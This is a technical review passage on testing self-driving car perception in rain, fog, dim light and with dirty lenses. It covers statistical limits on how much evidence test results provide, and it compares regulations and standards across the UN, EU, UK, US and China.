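The amount of rain that reaches the sensor may differ from the machine's setting. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at a German test site where a setting of 50 millimetres per hour produced about 31. In their own facility, with the machine set to drizzle, they measured rain at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres. Average rainfall along different paths ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 millimetres per hour. Moving the path sideways by about half a metre changed the average from 11.3 to 6.4.

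The drops also differed from natural ones. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster, but the artificial rain contained many small, slow drops. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both the amount of rain and the drop sizes along the path the sensor will use. They also cite a chamber test in which a lidar recorded more points from a target when the rain setting went up to 120 millimetres per hour, probably because the operators had changed the nozzles.

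Physical tests of dirt and wear are easier to repeat, as Stowe and colleagues showed with removable panels. A cheaper option is to photograph real dirt through a camera and lay the image over clean recordings. *PriorEye* (2026) used such overlays to test a driving model. A fixed overlay reproduces the shape of real dirt but not how dirt scatters the headlights of an approaching car.

The sources are most useful together. A team can use recordings to find conditions that hurt performance, simulation to find dangerous situations, and a track to check the most important cases with real sensors. Tests in natural bad weather then show whether the earlier tests missed something. If a system does well in simulated rain but badly in real rain, the team should correct the simulation before relying on its other results.

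### Lasting and combined faults

A test on separate images cannot show what happens when a fault lasts. Nascimento and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, which remain until repaired, from transient faults, which pass, and intermittent faults, which keep returning. Lasting faults, like the smear in the earlier example, are harder for a tracker to filter out. An intermittent fault can be worse for a monitor that raises an alarm only after a full second of bad images, because the fault may clear just before the second is up and then return.

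Each lasting fault needs at least two tests, one with the fault present from the start and one where it begins during the drive. A monitor that looks for sudden changes could catch the fault only in the second test. Tao and colleagues degraded every frame of each route, which tests lasting damage well but does not test the moment when a sensor fails. They also used some severities beyond those in the training data, so that the network could not rely on having learned each level.

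Combined faults need their own tests because a detector that tolerates each fault alone may fail when they occur together. In the earlier example of a coat against a wall, the difference in brightness was about seven times the noise by day and 0.7 times the noise in dim light. If dirt blocks half the light, these figures fall to about five and 0.5. The coat still stands out clearly by day, but in dim light an already weak signal gets weaker. Testing a dirty lens by day and a clean lens in dim light would not show how the detector performs when the lens is dirty and the light is dim.

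Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, as Vassilev and colleagues found. Adding one more weather factor with three levels would have increased their first set from 972 scenarios to 2,916. Alternatively, 18 well-chosen scenarios could cover every pair of settings in that first set. This would miss problems that need three particular conditions together, so testers should add combinations that often occur together, such as rain, darkness and oncoming headlights. Vassilev and colleagues suggest sampling at random or searching mainly where earlier tests found problems.

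### Closed-loop driving

In closed-loop driving, a small steering error can lead to a larger one, which a test on recorded data cannot show. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that recorded tests can penalise a safe path just because the original driver chose another, and that other road users in a recording cannot react. The paper recommends using both kinds of test, since closed-loop results also depend on the simulator and the car's controls.

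Lambertenghi and colleagues measured the difference on a real Volkswagen Passat. They first applied 72 degradations to recordings, then added the ones their computer could generate fast enough to the car's live sensor data. The car drove along a public street at 20 km/h, using either a network that steered from camera images or a separate system that detected obstacles with lidar.

| Degradation | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
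|---|---|---|
| Raindrops on camera | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera image compression | Mean squared steering error of 0.35 | Oversteered at the three highest of five severities |
| Random loss of lidar points | Kept 74% of detections | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Scattered noise in lidar points | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three severities |

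The recorded tests would have ranked both pairs in the wrong order. In the lidar runs, the detector sometimes lost nearby vehicles for a few frames. An average of 96% can hide such gaps, but a planner may start to move towards a parked car during one.

The road results are less certain than those from recordings because the team tested most severities only once, with 119 runs in all. A single failure could be due to chance. The street also had no junctions or pedestrian crossings, so the test could not show how the car would respond to crossing traffic.

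Computation speed also limited the tests. The camera fog model took 288 milliseconds per image, almost nine times the limit, so the team could not test it on the road. Two detailed snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per lidar scan. The team replaced some slow lidar models with simpler ones, but closed-loop results from a simplified fog model still need checking in real or artificial fog.

### A matrix for pedestrians at night with a dirty lens

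Suppose a car must brake for pedestrians in a city at up to 50 km/h, by day and night. The failure analysis shows that mud can cover part of the front camera. The team chooses four lens conditions and four lighting conditions:

| Lens | Day | Street lamps, 10 lux | Headlights only, 1 lux | 1 lux with oncoming headlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Reference | Darkness alone | Darkness alone | Darkness and dazzle |
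| 10% covered | Dirt alone | Combined | Combined | Combined |
| 30% covered | Dirt alone | Combined | Combined | Combined |
| Fully covered | Blank control | Blank control | Blank control | Blank control |

Each cell has one version with a pedestrian and one without, which gives 32 conditions. The lux values describe the light on the pedestrian. The position of the mud matters as much as its area, since mud in a corner of the image may hide nothing important. The team therefore puts the mud where the pedestrian will appear and repeats some cells with the same amount of mud elsewhere.

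The following invented results are for the headlights-only column. They cover 1,000 scenes with a pedestrian and the same 1,000 without:

| Lens covered | Reported when present | Reported when absent | Average score | Correct on the road | Alarms when present | Missed with no alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 900 | 5 | 0.91 | 90% | 20 | 98 |
| 10% | 780 | 10 | 0.88 | 80% | 300 | 140 |
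| 30% | 550 | 100 | 0.85 | 22% | 850 | 50 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0.80 | 5% | 1,000 | 0 |

The "correct on the road" column adjusts for how common pedestrians are. Half the test scenes contain a pedestrian, but on the road the share $\pi$ might be 5%. The expected share of correct detections is then

$$\frac{\pi h}{\pi h+(1-\pi)f}$$

With 30% of the lens covered, 550 of the test's 650 detections (85%) are correct, which matches the average confidence score. On the road, only 22% would be correct. Without the adjustment, the team would conclude that the detector was well calibrated when it was badly overconfident.

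The most false clears occur with 10% of the lens covered. The detector misses more pedestrians with 30% covered, but the monitor raises an alarm in most of those scenes. If the team had tested only a clean lens and a very dirty one, it would have missed the most dangerous condition. A more sensitive monitor would catch more of these errors, and the team could use the clean row to count the extra false alarms it caused.

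With the lens fully covered, the system produces 40 reports when a pedestrian is present and 40 when none is, so none of these reports is evidence of a pedestrian. The alarm works in all of these scenes, but the table does not show whether the car responds properly.

To check whether the car detects a pedestrian early enough to stop, the team drives it on a track with a dummy pedestrian. If the car reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A first detection at 15 metres would count as correct, but the car would still hit the dummy at about 32 km/h. In runs without the dummy, the team records any unnecessary braking. The team also covers the lens during a run and measures how long the car takes to raise an alarm and slow down.

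The track runs should include every row, since the vehicle can react late even with a clean lens. The number of runs and the pass marks depend on how much risk is acceptable.

### Rerunning the matrix after a change

The results apply only to the combination of hardware and software the team tested. After any change to the encoder, compression, camera or image processing, the team should rerun the whole matrix, including the controls and track runs, because the old operating threshold may no longer be suitable.

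Engineers cannot reliably predict which test cells a hardware or software change will affect. In tests by Karimov and colleagues, compression affected noisy images differently from blurred ones. A new noise filter could make night images look cleaner but erase a faint pedestrian, and it could remove the noise that the input monitor used as a warning. A camera with a smaller lens might lose more of its view to the same splash of mud. Tesla's FSD version 15, which has an upgraded vision encoder, would require a full rerun.

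The team should compare the old and new versions' results scene by scene. Suppose each version misses 220 pedestrians when 10% of the lens is covered. If the update fixed 90 of the old misses and introduced 90 others, the total would be the same despite a large change in which pedestrians were missed. The new misses might all involve people in dark clothing, or people close to the car.

Engineers who test repeatedly on the same scenes will gradually adjust the system to suit those scenes. The team should keep some scenes hidden from the developers and replace them once their results have influenced the design. It should also keep the original scenes, because a better score on new scenes alone could mean either that the system had improved or that the test had become easier.

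## How much evidence is enough and what the rules require

After testing a car on degraded data, the maker has to decide whether the car is safe enough to release. The maker should set the acceptable failure rates before the test, because afterwards it could choose limits the car already meets.

Even a perfect result leaves some doubt. If a car fails in a share $p$ of scenes, its chance of passing $n$ independent scenes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives a 5% chance of a perfect result is

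$$(1-p)^n=0.05\;\Rightarrow\;p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Under the rule of three, if a car has no failures in $n$ independent trials, its failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 2,000 scenes, the limit is 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. A car with a true failure rate of 0.1% would still pass all 2,000 about 14% of the time.

One failure in 2,000 scenes raises the limit to 0.24%, and two raise it to 0.31%. After fixing the fault, the team needs 2,000 new scenes without a failure to bring the limit back to 0.15%.

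### Why 2,000 frames are not 2,000 trials

At ten frames per second, 2,000 consecutive frames cover 200 seconds of driving. The road, the light and any dirt on the lens hardly change in that time, and a detector that finds a car in one frame will probably find it in the next. If the drive contains ten separate encounters with other road users, the frames are closer to ten independent trials than to 2,000. With no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is then about 26%, rather than the 0.15% that 2,000 independent trials would give.

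Survey statisticians use a formula for cases in between. If each clip has $m$ frames and the correlation between failures within a clip is $\rho$, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 clips of 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 frames are equivalent to about 40 independent trials, and the limit is about 7.5%. The team cannot estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so it has to use other data or count each clip as one trial.

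The DRIVE-C videos show how large the difference can be. Their 600 degraded clips contain 76,800 frames, which would give a limit of 0.004% if every frame were independent. But all the clips come from ten original ones, and counting only those ten as independent trials raises the limit to 26%.

Separate scenes can also share a weakness. If a simulator's fog does not glow in oncoming headlights, 2,000 scenes from that simulator will not show how the car handles the glow.

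### Rare conditions and exposure

To estimate failures on the road, the team weights the failure rate in each condition, $r_i$, by that condition's share of real encounters, $w_i$:

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

The following figures are invented and count pedestrians that a car misses:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Misses per 1,000 encounters in that condition | Contribution to the overall rate |
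|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clear day | 85% | 0.1 | 0.085 |
| Clear night | 12% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Rain at night | 2.5% | 5 | 0.125 |
| Fog | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| All | 100% | | 0.83 |

This car would meet an overall limit of 1 miss per 1,000 encounters even though it misses one pedestrian in ten in fog. In a valley where 5% of encounters happen in fog and correspondingly fewer on clear days, the same car would miss 5.3 per 1,000. A maker therefore needs a limit for each condition in the operational design domain (ODD) as well as an overall limit.

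The team also has to set the amount of testing separately for each condition. If it drew 2,000 scenes in proportion to exposure, only ten would have fog, and ten passes would leave the limit for fog at 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 foggy scenes without a failure. The team can test a much larger share of foggy scenes than the car will encounter, then weight the results by exposure.

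The weights need checking too. If the maker estimates them from its cars' own weather reports, and the cars often fail to recognise fog, fog will get too little weight.

When the results for a condition are clearly worse than its limit, the maker can improve the car or remove the condition from the ODD. Removing fog from the ODD helps only if the car detects fog in time to slow down or stop, so the input monitor needs its own limit. If there are too few scenes to tell whether the car meets the limit for a condition, the maker needs more before it releases the car in that condition.

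### Separate limits for phantom detections and false clears

Phantom detections and false clears need separate limits because a maker can reduce one by increasing the other. For example, a car that stopped for every shadow would have very few false clears but frequent phantom braking.

Missed pedestrians are best counted per encounter, because a miss can only happen when a pedestrian is present. Phantom braking can happen at any time, so it is best counted per hour or kilometre. If a car drives $T$ hours without phantom braking, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about $3/T$ per hour. Showing that a car brakes hard for a phantom less than once in 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without an incident. By the same rule, showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians takes about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss.

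The US rule on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, tests for both failure to brake and unnecessary braking. As issued in 2024, it requires cars to brake for vehicles, and for pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It also includes tests in which cars drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars, where the system must not add more than 0.25 g of braking.

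### Voluntary standards

Some hazards arise even when every part works as designed, such as when a camera faces low sun. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these hazards, while the older ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. Under ISO 21448, the maker looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, reduces the risk from those it knows about and tests for others it has not thought of. The standard applies to both driver assistance and automated driving. The maker sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria.

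ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, calls for makers to manage the errors that come from training data and from the model itself. If a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) includes fog, a training set with no fog would be a shortcoming to find and correct. The specification gives no general failure rate.

UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car never exceeds 40 km/h when visibility is below 50 metres. The evidence would include tests of the input monitor, and the argument would have to cover what happens when the monitor is wrong. The standard sets no pass mark for perception.

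These standards are voluntary, but regulators can refer to them. According to a summary on the document site GlobalAutoRegs, proposed guidance on the UN rules would cite China's standard on the safety of the intended functionality, which is also the subject of ISO 21448.

### United Nations rules

The UN vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is meant for countries, including the US, to incorporate into their own systems. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type.

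Neither the global technical regulation nor Regulation 185 directly bound makers in December 2026. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries are expected to start incorporating all or part of a global technical regulation into national rules, and to give written notice if they cannot. Regulation 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, because a treaty notification from the United Nations (2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July, and only if no more than a fifth of the parties object. UN News expected the new rules to enter into force sooner, within about a month.

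The draft text quoted in the law firm Sidley's analysis, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires the operational design domain (ODD) to cover weather and lighting, and requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects. It sets no single performance figure. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests.

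The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Under the guidance proposed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they apply this benchmark, and no single method would be presumed better. The benchmark suggests that a car with degraded sensing should slow down, as a careful driver who cannot see would, but it sets no limit on how often the car may fail to do so.

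SAE has proposed that degraded performance after release should count as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity within the ODD justify that (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). Weighting by exposure in this way could excuse a dangerous failure in fog because fog is rare. A separate limit for each condition would prevent that.

More changes are likely. In October, Japan proposed considering specific requirements for end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to reproduce or explain (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In November, seven parties including China, the EU and the US sought a mandate to amend both regulations, with draft proposals due by January 2028, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide.

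### Requirements in the EU, UK, US and China

The EU applies UN Regulation 171 to driver assistance. The regulation (published on EUR-Lex) allows for the possibility that a system may not recognise some environmental conditions, and it leaves the driver responsible.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles on predefined areas or routes, as well as automated valet parking. The version adopted in 2022 gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, but only as an example of an acceptable level. By the rule of three, demonstrating that level directly would take 30 million hours without a death, or about eight years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day. Makers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence before release.

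In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers, but the Act does not express this as a failure rate. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

The US has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must perceive the road. In its March report to Congress, NHTSA (2026) listed sensor degradation under research, citing the study by Stowe and colleagues. The new rulemakings in that report would adapt existing standards on lighting, wipers, defrosters and gear selection to vehicles without manual controls. The proposal on wipers and defrosters is for vehicles with no outward-facing cameras or sensors behind the windscreen, so it would not set rules for keeping such a camera's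 view clear.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting comments until July 2027. Crash reporting is mandatory for both automated driving and Level 2 assistance. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew the approval for this reporting, with fewer requirements. The agency can also seek a recall over a safety defect, and its Tesla investigation could lead to one.

China has issued separate mandatory standards for driver assistance and automated driving. The driver-assistance standard, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and combines track tests, road tests and a document review, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026). The standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later (GlobalAutoRegs). It requires the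 car to perform at least as safely as a competent, attentive driver. Authorities review the maker's safety organisation and safety file, and third parties test the system in simulation, on a track and on the road, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*.

Bad weather can have a minor place in track tests. The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation's draft standard, *Technical specification for closed test site of intelligent connected vehicle Part 1*, puts its methods for night and special weather in an informative annex, which offers guidance but adds no requirements.

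The position in December 2026 is:

| Standard or law | Binding? | Covers | Limit on perception failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No | Both | Maker sets it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | AI in either | Maker sets it |
| UL 4600 | No | Automation | Maker sets it |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, where countries apply it | Assistance | No failure rate |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | Only through national rules | Automation | Maker justifies it against a careful driver |
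| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet | Automation | Maker justifies it against a careful driver |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Yes | Automation | Maker sets it; the 2022 text gives an example for deaths |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Partly in force | Automation | Careful-driver benchmark, no number |
| US emergency braking standard | From September 2029, as issued | Assistance | Fixed track tests |
| US crash reporting | Yes | Both | None |
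| China GB 47955-2026 | From January 2027 | Assistance | Track and road tests, with document review |
| China GB 44721-2026 | From July 2027 for new types | Automation | Careful-driver benchmark, safety file and tests |

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Most public evaluations of driver assistance took place in ideal conditions, according to AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021). Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, added more varied conditions to its crash-avoidance tests in 2026. Carmakers predict how their cars will perform in the standard scenarios, and testers check a random selection. New "robustness layers" then vary those scenarios. Some change the other vehicle's speed or direction, while others cover darkness at 1 lux, glare, rain, fog, dirt and ice. The ratings are voluntary, but they influence buyers, which gives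 carmakers a reason to improve.

In *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (2026), Perez, Aparicio and colleagues measured how some of these layers affect sensors. They drove a saloon car fitted with a production-grade camera and radar towards test targets on a track, using satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres to establish the true positions. At night the camera detected the target much less often and made larger errors in measuring the target's distance and speed. Changing the target's heading also reduced the camera's detection rate beyond 100 metres. None of the layers tested had much effect on the radar.

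Perez and colleagues conclude that makers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. Their tests support this only for the layers they covered. They did not test rain, fog or dirt, and they expect the layers left for road testing to have a significant effect on perception. The study also cannot show whether the layers cause phantom detections, because the team kept only the detection closest to the target and discarded even that one if it was too far from the target.

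Euro NCAP often accepts data from public roads as evidence for the perception layers. For rain, fog and dirt, a rating may therefore depend on data that the maker collected, without a matched clear scene for comparison.

### Fixed public tests or the maker's own argument

Fixed public tests are useful mainly because anyone can repeat them and compare the results. They also give a regulator a clear basis for rejecting a car. US law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, argues that the UN's careful-driver benchmark meets neither requirement. The group wants performance measures and acceptance criteria for specific scenarios. It also argues that rules about a maker's internal processes do not guarantee a minimum level of safety.

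A fixed set of tests can expose a bad system, but passing it does not show that a system rarely fails. Thirty track tests without a failure only put the failure rate below about 10%. Makers who know the tests in advance can also tune their cars to pass them. The same test may also be harder for some cars than others. Fog, for example, is usually less of a problem for a car that relies on radar than for one that relies on cameras.

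A safety case can address the hazards of a particular vehicle in a particular place, such as dust for a desert robotaxi or road salt for a lorry in the Alps, and can combine simulation, track tests and road data to support claims about failures too rare to measure directly. But the maker chooses the claims, the scenes and often the limits. A maker could count each frame as a separate trial, or leave out scenes without a pedestrian, and the safety case could still convince a reviewer who saw only the totals.

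The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the draft UN requirements for credible simulation too prescriptive, partly because they cover the qualifications of individual staff. That may be excessive, but if simulated fog supports a release decision, someone outside the company should check that it resembles real fog. The group also argues that a rule against causing collisions cannot be absolute, and it gives blocked sensors as one reason. A sudden splash of mud might justify an exception, but fog and gradual dirt buildup on a lens are foreseeable, and a car can slow down for them.

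Fixed tests and safety cases can work together, as they do in China's standard for automated driving. A public test could set a minimum, for example by measuring misses and false braking at 1 lux with part of the lens covered, at severities the maker does not know beforehand. The safety case would cover the rest of the operational design domain (ODD) and state a failure limit and the number of independent trials for each condition.

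Monitoring after release can add evidence, but if it uses the same sensors as the car, it will miss the same objects. In research that the European Commission presented in October, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.88. But a car will not record its distance to a lorry it fails to detect. NHTSA is researching independent trip recorders for automated vehicles, which could provide a separate record of what was on the road.
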